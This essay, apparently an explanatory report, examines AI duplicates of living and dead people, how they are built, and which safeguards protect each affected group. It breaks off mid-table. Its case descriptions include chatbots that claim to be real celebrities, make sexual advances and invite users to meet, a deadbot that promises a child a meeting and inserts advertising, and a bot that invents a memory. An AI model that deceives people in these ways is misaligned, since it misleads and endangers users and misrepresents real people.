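# Reducing the harms of AI duplicates of living and dead people for each group they affect

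## What is a digital duplicate, and what does mitigating its harms mean?

A digital duplicate is an AI system made to speak, look or act like a particular real person, living or dead. The video-call company Zoom has announced plans for digital clones that would attend meetings on a user's behalf, and *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (Marketplace, 2026) reports a growing market for duplicates of the dead. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm introduced the term and defined digital duplicates as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) adopts this definition for a study of Holocaust testimony. A duplicate of someone who has died is a deadbot. Other writers call it a griefbot, thanabot, ghostbot or postmortem avatar, and *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and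 Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) found that the literature uses these words more or less interchangeably.

A "partial" duplicate copies only some of a person's attributes. A chatbot can copy how a philosopher argues without copying the philosopher's face. The makers of the film *Rogue One* copied the face of Carrie Fisher's Princess Leia but not how Fisher thought. Danaher and Nyholm call the chatbot a cognitive duplicate and the film likeness a visual one, and they expect combinations. They also separate duplicates that do one job, such as performing a concert, from duplicates that will talk about anything. This second distinction probably matters more for harm, because the latter are bound to get questions nobody planned for.

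"Semi-autonomous" means that the system acts without a human directing each action. This excludes video-game avatars, which the player controls, and static memorials such as gravestones and preserved social-media profiles, which display what the dead person or the mourners put there and cannot reply. The words "real people" exclude AI characters that aren't based on a particular person. An AI pop star may have learned from thousands of singers without representing any of them, whereas an AI Paul McCartney represents a man with a reputation, a family and an interest in what it sings.

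### How developers build one

Developers can make a duplicate in several ways, which differ most in how far the duplicate can go beyond the person's own words. Extrapolated speech consists of words that a model generates and that the person never said or wrote. A statement has source grounding if someone can trace it to something the person recorded or wrote.

The most cautious method plays only recorded answers, with no extrapolated speech. For Dimensions in Testimony, a collection of interactive interviews with Holocaust survivors, an interviewer asks up to 2,000 questions and the crew films each answer as a separate clip, according to the USC Shoah Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). A museum visitor later asks a question aloud and gets a clip in reply. *New Dimensions in Testimony* (Traum, Jones and colleagues, 2015) explains how the system chooses the clip, using the example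 of Pinchas Gutter, the first survivor in the project. Speech recognition turns the visitor's question into text. A classifier, trained on questions paired with suitable answers, predicts which words a good answer would contain and ranks the clips by how well they match. If the best clip scores below a set threshold, the system plays a stock clip in which Gutter asks to hear the question again or changes the subject.

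In early tests, the bank of just over 1,700 recorded utterances contained an answer to 95% of the questions people asked. The software found an appropriate answer a little more than two-thirds of the time. When it failed, it usually played a stock clip, and it gave wrong answers much less often. These figures are more than ten years old, and the matching has presumably improved since then because foundation staff periodically read the logs and link questions to better clips by hand.

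The team could have used 3D animation to smooth the joins between clips, but chose visible dissolves so that every frame comes from the original interview. The software still has some influence over what Gutter appears to mean. In an interview republished as March of the Living's *The virtual Holocaust survivor*, Traum said that every word comes from Gutter, while the technology selects which recording to present. In a museum session described in the 2015 paper, someone in the audience asked what Gutter did in the first years after liberation. The guide relayed this as what he did immediately afterwards, and the system played Gutter's own story about the day the guards disappeared, which answered a slightly different question from the one the audience member had asked.

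Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, counts over a dozen museums using these interviews and calls them "non-generative". The Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York filmed ten survivors for a similar exhibit and deliberately avoided generative AI (Mann Publications, 2025). Whether such a system is a duplicate is debatable. Kozlovski and Makhortykh call it a "digital copy" and reserve "duplicate" for systems that generate new answers, but a few pages later they call the survivor Eva Kor's recorded interview her digital duplicate. It is a limiting case because the software selects recorded answers autonomously but doesn't compose new ones.

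A duplicate can also be built from letters and diaries instead of filmed answers. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes a chatbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made of his late father, Fred, which replies only with exact quotations from papers Fred left behind. A system like this searches the archive for the passage closest to the question and returns it. Nothing in the reply is invented, but the words can appear out of context. For example, a line meant to console one correspondent can be returned as advice to a grandchild. If a language model paraphrases the passages to make the reply smoother, it can also add things the person never wrote.

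The next method needs no archive. A builder types a description of the person into a general chatbot, perhaps with some of their messages, and instructs it to answer in character. The underlying model is unchanged and fills gaps in the description from its general training. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder did this with 16 bereaved people, according to InternetUA's *Люди виявилися у захваті від «ШІ-привидів» померлих родичів* (2026). On a video call, a facilitator asked each participant about the dead person's life and character, important memories and the names the two had used for each other. A second researcher entered the answers into a language model during the call. By the end of the interview, the participant could talk to a deadbot based entirely on their own account.

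A duplicate built this way can say anything, including about the past. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) retells a case from a study at Fudan University in Shanghai. A woman set up a chatbot of her grandmother from her own memories and showed it a photograph. It described a windy day when the woman, then a girl, had refused to wear a scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the chatbot had made it up, and only her dead grandmother could have told her.

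Fine-tuning changes the model's internal parameters. A developer takes a model that has already learned to write and trains it further on one person's texts, which makes it more likely to produce sentences in that person's style. Eugenia Kuyda, an engineer, trained a neural network on text messages from her friend Roman after he died in an accident. A research team made DigiDan, a text duplicate of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent, and found that experts on his work often had difficulty telling its output from his own writing.

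This sort of training best captures a person's manner. It keeps no link between the sentences the model generates and those it was trained on, so even a true statement comes without a source, and the model will answer just as fluently about events after the person's death. Kozlovski and Makhortykh add that models drift towards the most common patterns in their data. For example, Eva Kor publicly forgave the Nazis, which few survivors did, and a model trained mostly on other testimonies could easily lose her forgiveness.

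Developers can add a cloned voice or a moving face to any of these. Speech software learns a voice from recordings and reads out whatever text it receives, and video software matches the lips and expression to the sound. One service, Re;memory, builds its virtual likeness from a seven-hour session of filming and interview. In June 2026 Germany's Social Democratic Party presented an AI version of Jeanette Wolff, a Holocaust survivor who sat in the Bundestag, that introduced itself as her in the first person. Ginsburg (2026), in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, condemns the project as sacrilege and contrasts a real woman full of contradictions with a clone that recites fashionable phrases. Although the face and voice add no words, they make it harder to tell where the words came from, because nothing on the screen distinguishes a sentence the person once recorded from one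 that software has just voiced.

These methods can be combined. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe a hypothetical duplicate of a survivor that rephrases her testimony and answers questions she never addressed, using a synthetic version of her voice and generated video. Morris and Brubaker describe "generative ghosts" that could carry out tasks as well as talk, and even earn money for the dead person's descendants.

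### Whom duplicates affect

Five groups have something at stake:

- The represented person, living or dead, whose words and likeness the duplicate imitates. Survivors of atrocities belong here when a museum duplicates them.
- Bereaved users, who knew the dead person and talk to the deadbot.
- Relatives and others close to the represented person, who did not make the duplicate and may never open it.
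- Audiences with no personal tie, such as pupils, museum visitors, viewers or a court.
- Developers, who build the duplicate or its platform, and deployers, such as a museum or an employer, who put it in front of people.

Relatives are the easiest group to overlook. Kozlovski and Makhortykh organise their analysis around survivors, users, and those who design and deploy duplicates, and they mention relatives mainly as people who might consent on a survivor's behalf or sue for defamation.

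Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska instead group people by what they do with the data. A data donor is the person whose data goes into the deadbot. A data recipient holds that data after the donor's death, typically because the two exchanged messages. A service interactant is the person meant to talk to the deadbot. "Donor" is slightly misleading because the definition also covers people whose data someone else handed over without their agreement.

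One person can hold two of these roles. For example, Roman was the donor, while Kuyda was both recipient and interactant. When she released the bot to the public, strangers became interactants too, as did friends and family who had supplied nothing. Their reactions were mixed. A brother who objects to a deadbot and never uses it might hold none of the three roles, which is a good reason to keep the list of groups alongside the list of roles.

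### Harm, risk and what remains

A harm is a setback that someone suffers, such as a mourner coming to believe in an outing that never happened. A risk is the possibility of a harm, and analysts usually grade it by the harm's likelihood and severity. A safeguard is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Mitigation is the whole set of safeguards, and residual risk is the risk a given group still faces when all of them are working.

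For example, raising the threshold in Dimensions in Testimony makes Gutter less likely to seem to give an absurd answer, but it also means more visitors will hear him ask them to repeat a question he answered on film. Traum and colleagues set the threshold where the two kinds of error balance best on their training data, and they generally prefer a non-answer to a wrong one. Some mismatched clips still get through. The remaining risk falls on Gutter, whose words are played in response to the wrong question, and on visitors who take them at face value.

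### The permissibility principle

Danaher and Nyholm wanted a test that people with very different moral views could accept. They hold that creating and using a duplicate is permissible in any context that meets five conditions:

1. There is "informed consent to the creation and ongoing use of a digital duplicate". The represented person knows who is copying them and why, agrees to it, and can withdraw later.
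2. There is "at least some minimal positive value realised by its creation and use". The bar is low and mainly excludes duplicates made to torment, manipulate or defraud.
3. There is "transparency in interactions between the duplicate and third parties". People know that they are dealing with a duplicate.
4. There is "appropriate harm/risk mitigation". Someone takes real steps to reduce the harms the duplicate could cause.
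5. There is no reason to think that the context requires "real, authentic presence". A husband who sends his duplicate to hear about his wife's day has missed the point of listening.

Danaher and Nyholm offer the five conditions as jointly sufficient, so a duplicate that meets them all is permissible, though it may still be a bad idea. They do not claim that each condition is necessary, so failing one does not by itself make a duplicate impermissible. For example, they suggest that researchers might duplicate a recently dead politician without consent if doing so is in the public interest. They also say that a duplicate becomes less permissible the further it falls short of the conditions, which does not follow if the conditions are only sufficient. If permissibility does come in degrees, the principle works as a checklist for finding what is wrong with a duplicate. Kozlovski and Makhortykh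 use it in much this way, but they also think that minimal value is too weak a requirement for genocide testimony, where they would ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Danaher and Nyholm suspect that mitigation is the hardest condition to meet, partly because it is unclear what counts as "appropriate" mitigation. A developer can plan against a concrete danger such as identity theft. But Danaher and Nyholm also worry that copying people will erode the value we place on individuality, and it is hard to say what would safeguard against that. Someone has to decide who must reduce the risks and, since nobody can eliminate them all, how much reduction is enough.

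Danaher and Nyholm's deeper worry is about losing control of duplicates. A biological copy of a person would be in one place at a time, and others could lock it in a room. Digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy, as the music industry learned from piracy, and a duplicate made for one setting can turn up in another. Danaher and Nyholm compare this to the fear of losing control of a superintelligent AI, except that a duplicate need not be clever for this to happen. They leave open whether security measures or a "kill" switch could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

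The piracy comparison fits some duplicates better than others. A museum that runs a recorded interview on its own machines can switch it off. A thief who copied the files would have only the survivor's real answers, though he could cut them up or train a voice clone on them. For a prompted chatbot, the comparison, if anything, understates the problem. The Colorado researchers needed only one mourner's recollections and a general-purpose model, so deleting such a deadbot does little to stop someone else who remembers the dead person from making another.

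## Why can one safeguard not protect everyone?

A developer would have an easier job if one measure, such as a clear label or a signed consent form, made a duplicate safe for everyone it affects. The argument that no such measure exists runs as follows:

1. A duplicate harms different groups through different chains of events. Call each chain a path.
2. A safeguard reduces a harm only if it acts somewhere on that harm's path.
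3. No safeguard that someone adds to a finished duplicate acts on every path.
4. So anyone who runs a duplicate and wants to protect every group needs several safeguards.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh reach much the same conclusion about duplicates of Holocaust survivors, and add that applying several safeguards raises the cost of building and running a duplicate. It is almost true by definition that a safeguard must act on the path that leads to a harm. It is less obvious that the paths are separate, or that no single safeguard covers them all. The conclusion is also weaker than it may look, because "several" could mean two safeguards for five groups.

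### Three invented services

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska illustrate the separate paths with three invented companies, each with taglines, mock advertisements and a short fictional story about its customers. This method, called design fiction, uses an imaginary product to work out what a plausible one could do to people. Nowaczyk-Basińska told Science News, in *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?*, that the stories concern what is technically and socially possible now.

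MaNana, the first company, lets people build a deadbot of their grandmother. Bianca uploads texts and voice messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier. She can't afford fifty euros a month, so she uses the free version, which sometimes puts advertisements in the deadbot's replies. The deadbot reproduces Laura's dialect and even her typing mistakes. One evening Bianca calls it while making Laura's carbonara, and it advises her to order a portion from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected Laura's memory. She would like to say a proper goodbye, but the app lets her delete her account but not the deadbot.

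The harm falls mainly on Laura, whose deadbot now advertises takeaway food in her voice. She died before such services were widely known and had no chance to refuse. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose that the service prompt customers who are building a deadbot to think about what the dead person would have wanted, and that it retire deadbots respectfully, either on request or after a long period without use. Neither measure would have kept the advertisement out of the conversation. Even if Bianca had answered every prompt honestly and concluded that Laura wouldn't have minded a deadbot, the company would still have needed to earn money from the free version.

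In the story of Paren't, an app for bereaved children, the person represented consents about as fully as anyone could. Anna, who is terminally ill, uploads her own messages, photos and recordings and corrects the deadbot's answers. After her funeral, her husband, John, introduces it to their eight-year-old son, Sam. When Sam talks about his mother in the past tense, the deadbot corrects him, and later it starts to describe a meeting in person. John notices none of this and assumes the app is working well.

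For users in general, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend explaining before the first conversation that the deadbot is an AI and what risks it carries, with warnings that psychologists have helped to write. They don't think this is enough to protect a child, so they would restrict deadbots to adults. Their evidence is indirect because hardly anyone has studied children who grieve with an AI. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who has watched children play with robotic toys for decades, found them willing to think of the toys as "sort of alive". In an interview with Science News, Nowaczyk-Basińska said the most vulnerable people should not have access to the technology until someone can show it is harmless.

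The third service, Stay, harms people through unwanted emails and a contract they can't end. Henry, who is in palliative care, secretly makes a deadbot of himself and names his adult children, Rebecca and Simon, as its users. A few days after his funeral, each gets an email with a link. Simon would rather grieve in his own way and ignores it, so the company sends him reminders, along with emails that the deadbot wrote. Rebecca finds the conversations comforting at first and then exhausting. When she asks the company to switch the deadbot off, it refuses because Henry has paid for twenty years in advance.

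All of this can happen even if Henry's deadbot says nothing false or out of character. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska propose mutual consent as a safeguard, which means a company needs explicit agreement from both the person it copies and the intended users. They also want deadbots confined to dedicated platforms that send no notifications elsewhere, and a considerate way for users to leave.

Invented stories cannot show how often such harms occur, but they do show that harm can reach different people by different paths. Anna's consent did not protect Sam, and a warning inside the app would not have protected Simon, who never opened it. The stories match the groups so neatly partly because Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska split up the analysis for clarity, and they say that each service affects all the groups. The carbonara advertisement, for instance, insults Laura and spoils Bianca's calls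 in a single sentence, so a rule against advertising would have helped them both. Because paths can overlap, it is too strong to claim that every harm has a path entirely of its own.

Real cases also show that consent and labels can leave harms unaddressed. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) discusses Michael Bommer, a man with terminal cancer who recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could synthesise his voice. He welcomed the project and spoke about it publicly, but his wife wasn't sure she would use the result. His consent was about as strong as consent can be, but it gave no indication of how the conversations would affect her.

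In 2024, videos on Chinese platforms showed an AI version of the singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans years after his death. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the videos taken down. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a label could have told viewers the videos were synthetic, but not who had authorised them. Even the family's permission would not have shown that the words were based on anything Qiao had said.

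### What each safeguard reaches

The table applies this reasoning to six common safeguards. Consent means that the represented person agrees to the duplicate. An AI label identifies the duplicate as a machine. An output filter blocks certain kinds of replies before anyone sees them. Session limits cap how long or how often someone can talk to the duplicate. A complaint route lets people object and get a review even if they have no account. Insurance pays for legal claims against the developer or deployer. The table's entries are inferred from how each safeguard works, not from trials.

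| Safeguard | Represented person | Bereaved users | Relatives | Audiences | Developers and deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes: they can refuse or set terms | No: Anna agreed, and Sam still suffered | No: someone else's agreement does not answer their objection | No: a willing person's duplicate can still mislead | Partly: removes one ground for a lawsuit |
| AI label | Partly: warns that the words may not be theirs | Partly: corrects a mistake about what it is, but attachment can remain | No: they already know it is an AI | Yes: they know that no person is speaking, though not which words are invented | Partly: helps against a charge of deception |
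| Output filter | Yes: blocks disgraceful statements that the developer foresaw | Partly: could block a promise to meet, but not dependence | Partly: could block private facts about them, but the duplicate still exists | Partly: catches some falsehoods | Partly: fewer scandals |
| Session limits | No: misquoting someone takes seconds | Yes: less time in which to become dependent | No: Simon never started a session | No: a short visit is long enough to mislead | No: a single bad answer can cause a scandal |
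| Complaint route | Partly: the living can use it, while the dead need someone to act for them | Partly: can correct a fault after it has hurt them | Yes: they can object without an account | Partly: they can report errors they notice | Partly: early warning of a dispute |
| Insurance | Only money, if a living person wins a claim | Only money, if they win a claim | Only money, if they win a claim | No: a misled visitor rarely has a claim worth bringing | Yes: covers legal costs and damages within the policy |

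The output filter gives all five groups some protection, but only against harm caused by what the duplicate says. A filter could pass every email sent to Simon, because their content was harmless and the problem was that he didn't want them. It also has no bearing on whether Laura would have agreed to a deadbot, or on Henry's twenty-year contract.

The word "consent" can refer to two safeguards, since asking Henry protects Henry and asking Simon protects Simon. Mutual consent requires both, so it covers more than the consent row in the table. But it gives Rebecca no way to end a deadbot she once agreed to use, so Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also propose opt-out and retirement procedures. They say their recommendations help only if providers follow all of them at once.

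Services often provide one safeguard without another. Shi and DiFranzo examined what 93 services tell the public, including memorial sites, companion chatbots and voice-cloning tools. Of these, 34 used a clear AI label and another 32 relied on context to show that AI was involved. Only 11 described a reasonably clear process for reporting an impersonation or requesting a takedown, while 52 offered a generic report form and 18 showed no way to report. One person coded the audit, which covered only public pages. Some of these services may therefore handle complaints well in private, but a relative without an account would have no way of knowing that.

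Once a duplicate exists, switching it off is the one measure that acts on nearly every path. This stops the replies and emails, and may stop the charges. It can't recall a video that strangers have already copied, and the mourner who valued the deadbot loses it. Shi and DiFranzo warn that automatically deleting a whole memorial can harm the account holder, who may have irreplaceable recordings stored there. The premise should therefore be narrowed to the claim that no safeguard acts on every path if it leaves the duplicate running.

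### Outlawing duplicates

If switching a duplicate off protects nearly everyone, a ban on building duplicates should protect everyone. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, Dennett (2023) wanted the law to forbid both making "counterfeit people" and passing them along. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces the passage in which he called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and gave his reasons. He expected them to do enormous damage to trust, even if people learn to expose them. He also feared that governments, companies and the very rich would use them to capture people's attention and manipulate them, undermining the informed consent of the governed on which democracy depends. He warned that these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

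John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs the steps in between. People instinctively attribute a mind to anything that behaves like a person, and they tend to trust it. Machines that exploit this instinct force everyone to keep checking whether they are talking to a human. Eventually people tire of checking, give up and become passive, and passive citizens cannot hold anyone to account.

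Dennett objected to any AI that can pass for a person, whether or not it copies a real one. His concerns about deception and political manipulation don't fit private deadbots well. Bianca knows that her grandmother is dead, and Simon isn't in danger of mistaking the emails for his father. A ban based on those concerns would also cover services whose main harms are different.

Dennett may not have needed a complete ban, because he also proposed a watermark similar to the hidden pattern that protects banknotes. Phones, computers and televisions would detect it and warn the user, and anyone who disabled it would face "horrific penalties". Developers would be liable for misuse of their products. A rule about watermarks makes sense only if watermarked systems remain in use, and the watermark would then do no more than any other AI label. Qiao's fans would know that the video was fake, but his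 father's objection would remain.

If Dennett's proposal is read as a complete ban, it would block every path to harm, at least on paper. This doesn't contradict the argument that one safeguard can't protect everyone, which concerns duplicates that somebody has decided to run, but under a complete ban there would be no such duplicates. The usual objection is that a ban would also remove the benefits. Danaher notes that person-like AI can strengthen people's control over their lives as well as weaken it, for example through personal tutoring, and that Dennett has to assume the bad uses will far outweigh the good. For deadbots, the benefit is mostly comfort. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) reports that some early users found the conversations cathartic and felt less lonely or guilty.

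*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) makes a more specific case for therapist-supervised deadbots. In an "empty chair" exercise, a patient speaks to a chair as if the dead person were sitting in it, and a deadbot could reply. Alternatively, the patient could benefit from making the deadbot, much as people in art therapy do from drawing someone they have lost or filling a scrapbook. The paper claims only that these benefits are possible in principle.

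The benefits that a ban would prevent are therefore uncertain. Spitale and Germani say that research on users is still scarce, and they cite the ethicist Nora Lindemann's view that developers should have to prove a deadbot safe and effective before many people use it. This uncertainty counts against banning every duplicate, because the possible gains are real and differ greatly between a therapist's office and a museum. It is a much weaker argument against a narrow ban, such as keeping deadbots away from children, where nobody has shown a benefit and the possible harm is serious. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) take this kind of case-by-case view in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*. They treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts and weigh harm and proportionality differently in medicine, education, memorials and entertainment.

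A ban would also miss some duplicates. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reject even a narrower ban on re-creating relatives and friends who never consented, partly because companies would struggle to verify a dead person's consent. A complete ban would avoid that problem, since consent would no longer matter, but it would still have to stop private individuals from making duplicates with a general-purpose chatbot. Anyone upset by an illegal duplicate would need a way to complain and get it removed, so a country with a ban would still need some of the safeguards in the table.

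### Building safeguards in from the start

A more serious challenge to the idea that one safeguard cannot protect everyone comes from choices developers make before they build anything. Limiting a duplicate to recorded answers, as Dimensions in Testimony does, helps three groups: the dead person is not given invented opinions, school classes do not hear about invented historical events, and the museum that runs the duplicate has fewer scandals to fear. Spitale and Germani suggest something similar when they discuss limiting avatars to the person's actual recorded words.

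The journalist James Vlahos made the Dadbot, a chatbot based on his father, John. After John learned that he was terminally ill, he gave about a dozen hour-long interviews, which came to some 200 pages of transcript. Vlahos then wrote a program that matched what a user typed to prepared stories, jokes, songs and clips of John's voice. It sometimes failed to answer, or answered awkwardly. Shi and DiFranzo see this as partly an advantage, because a missing answer shows the user where the record ends, whereas a fluent model can fill the gap with a guess.

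This objection refutes any version of the argument in which each safeguard serves only one group. But the choice protects many groups because it removes extrapolated speech, which can cause harm in many ways. An early choice doesn't always protect so widely. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest designing duplicates that never ask the user questions and keep no memory of past conversations, so that people are less likely to grow attached. Those choices are also made early, but they mainly protect users.

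Recorded answers would also fail to prevent some harms, as the three invented services show. MaNana could no longer make Laura recommend a delivery company, but it could still run an advertisement between two of her voice messages, and she would still not have agreed to any of it. Paren't would probably stop promising Sam a meeting, but Anna might well have recorded herself saying she would always be there for him, and an eight-year-old could take that literally. Stay could send Simon as many emails as before.

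People can dispute who has the right to make a memorial even when nothing in it talks, as when someone puts up a photograph that a sister wants taken down. All 24 static memorial sites in Shi and DiFranzo's audit gave the public too little information about consent or authority. John's participation in the Dadbot made it clear where its words came from, but the public record contains no general family process for deciding who inherits the program or who may delete it.

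The restriction also has drawbacks. Kozlovski and Makhortykh note that a visitor cannot interrupt a recorded survivor to ask for clarification, or explore anything the interviewer didn't cover. People who died without giving interviews may have left too little material for a useful duplicate. These drawbacks are smaller than those of a ban, but they affect some of the same people.

A developer can prevent more harms by making more choices early. Spitale and Germani's conditions for an acceptable deadbot include the dead person's intent while alive, mutual consent, limited use of data, clear disclosure, restricted purposes and access, oversight by the family or estate, and very little freedom for the system to act on its own. Together these would have prevented most of what goes wrong in the three stories. Early design can therefore replace several later additions, but it still consists of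 several safeguards, because each of the seven conditions does a different job.

Each group can suffer harms that a safeguard chosen for another group doesn't prevent. A developer who has protected Laura's dignity still has to check separately what could happen to Sam and to Simon. But safeguards don't match groups one to one. Restricting a duplicate to recorded answers can serve three groups, while Sam alone needed both an age limit and a deadbot that didn't promise to meet him.

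## What harms a living person who is duplicated, and what protects them?

A duplicate can benefit a living person as well as harm them. *Deepfakes and Beyond* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes a duplicate that the online personality Kaitlyn "Amouranth" Siragusa launched of herself in October 2024, which holds sexually explicit conversations with paying subscribers. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reported on bots that flirted with strangers under Swift's name. The services were similar, but Siragusa chose hers and earns money from it, while nobody had asked Swift for permission.

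Most documented harms to living people come from duplicates made without their consent or used in ways they didn't agree to. These harms include fraud, lost income, unwanted exposure and speech falsely attributed to them, and one duplicate can cause several.

### Impersonation and fraud

Kozlovski retells a case from *The New Yorker* in which scammers woke a couple, Robin and Steve, with a phone call that used cloned voices of Steve's elderly parents. A man then came on the line, claimed to have a gun to the mother's head and demanded $750, which the couple sent. The scam also harmed the parents, because their son now has a reason to doubt a genuine call from them.

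A chatbot can keep up an impersonation with thousands of people at once. Reuters found dozens of bots on Meta's platforms that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others. Users built many of them with a Meta tool, and a Meta employee built at least three. Over several weeks of tests, the bots' replies often included claims to be the real star, and routinely included sexual advances and invitations to meet.

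Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but a spokesman said the celebrity bots were acceptable if they were labeled as parody. Some had no label. A Swift bot labeled "parody" still flirted with the tester, and the employee's Swift bots issued invitations to the singer's home in Nashville.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, told Reuters that such bots could endanger stars who already deal with stalkers. A 76-year-old man with cognitive problems accepted an invitation from a different Meta chatbot to meet in person, and he fell and died on the way. That chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had developed with the influencer Kendall Jenner.

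### Taking the value of someone's work

In 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched "expert review", a feature that gave paying users AI-generated comments on their drafts under the names of real people, including Stephen King, Steven Pinker and many lesser-known academics. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), the company does not appear to have asked any of them for permission. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, accusing it of misappropriating the names and identities of hundreds of people (*Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, 2026). Superhuman withdrew the feature and apologised, but said the legal claims had no merit.

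Grammarly said the comments were only "inspired by" the experts' published work. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that the company had used the names to make its feedback seem more credible. His explanation is hard to dispute, since Grammarly could otherwise have left the names out.

Kaag has a chatbot of his own, made with his consent. He decided what to contribute and spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind. Under a contract, the software inserts this commentary word for word into conversations with readers and credits him.

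Copyright often won't help someone in Angwin's position, because a duplicate can exploit a person's work without repeating it. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) built DigiDan, a duplicate of Daniel Dennett, and ran its answers through a plagiarism checker. The checker matched none of them to the books and articles used in training. The team warns that ideas borrowed this way may be impossible to detect as plagiarism.

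Performers and writers in the United States can turn instead to the right of publicity, which lets a person control the commercial use of their name, image, voice and likeness. By 2020, 35 states recognised it (Rijo, *Explaining right of publicity*, 2026). The singer Jason Isbell and other musicians are relying on it in a case against Suno, an AI music service (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). They say a user can type in an artist's name and get songs and cover art that evoke the artist. A judge let the case continue in November 2026 (The Tokyo Ticker, *Your voice is not a genre*, 2026).

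Employees are in a weaker position, because their employer may own much of the material needed to duplicate them. Hou (2026) reports in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* that staff at a gaming media company in Shandong, China, recently began getting messages from a system that introduced itself as the digital avatar of a former colleague, who had worked in human resources. The Jerusalem Post adds that the avatar sends interview invitations and makes slides and spreadsheets, and that a current employee called it "a bit clumsy". The same employee said the man had consented, though that account comes from inside the company and not from him.

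People disagree about who should own an employee's duplicate. Josh Bersin's *Arriving now the digital twin* (2025) suggests that companies own what employees create at work, so a company could keep a duplicate to retain a departing employee's knowledge, though Bersin, a consultant, notes that he is not a lawyer. In MPA's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, an employer named Skellett disagrees. He says a company only rents its workers, and so could rent the duplicate after the worker leaves. The law firm Gowling WLG considers the question legally unsettled and advises employers to address it in the contract. Bersin's argument fits documents better than duplicates, because a company may own every spreadsheet an employee made without having any right to answer colleagues in that employee's name.

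### Losing control over how one appears

When Reuters' testers asked for intimate pictures, Meta's bots produced photorealistic images of adult celebrities in lingerie or in the bath. Meta blamed poor enforcement of its policies. People who are not famous also face this. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women who say that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, generated sexual images of them, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A duplicate with a face can cause the same injury as a still image, though a still image is not itself a duplicate.

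Duplication can also harm someone who agreed to part of the arrangement. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* describes a lawsuit by a woman who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY. She says the company then made an AI version of her and posted a video showing it partly nude.

Some duplicates stay private. Kozlovski discusses an example by the philosopher Paula Sweeney in which John makes a chatbot of his former partner, Abigail, to continue the relationship. Sweeney thinks that knowing about the chatbot would feel like harassment to Abigail. Kozlovski doubts that the law would help her, because John doesn't publish the chatbot or make money from it.

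Danaher and Nyholm consider a milder case. They ask whether an employee who may throw darts at a picture of the boss may also make a chatbot of the boss for the same purpose. They answer that a chatbot needs far more personal data and is unlikely to stay private. According to an article on longform.social, people can already make such copies with Colleague Skill, free software posted by a Shanghai engineer. It turns chat histories, emails and internal documents into a copy of a co-worker or boss.

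Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI raises the question of whether a person can suffer this harm without being copied. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a ChatGPT voice called Sky, which many listeners thought resembled Johansson's performance as an AI in the film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, and that she had declined. He contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI stopped offering the voice, but said that it was the natural voice of a different actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson.

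If OpenAI's account is correct, Sky was the voice of another actress, who had consented, and not a duplicate of Johansson. But Altman invited the comparison by posting the word "her" on the day of the demonstration. In 1988 a US federal appeals court held that Bette Midler could sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer had deliberately imitated her. A rule against deliberate imitation seems better than one against every resemblance, which would stop the actress OpenAI recorded from selling her own voice.

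### False speech, and the DigiDan experiment

Angwin objected to the quality of Grammarly's advice as well as the use of her name. LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) quotes her complaint that the edits attributed to her made sentences worse and more complex. Defamation law covers only part of this problem, since it generally requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A duplicate can also attribute to someone a respectable opinion they don't hold, which may not damage their reputation and which few people will notice.

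For the DigiDan experiment, Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's strongest language models, on 15 books and 269 articles that Dennett had given them. They wrote ten questions on topics such as consciousness, free will and God. Dennett answered each in writing, and the team collected four answers to each from DigiDan, the fine-tuned model. They discarded answers that were too short, one that was potentially offensive and one that described Dennett in the third person, but they never chose answers for quality.

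Participants then saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick out Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Participants | Number | Correct | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of DigiDan's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
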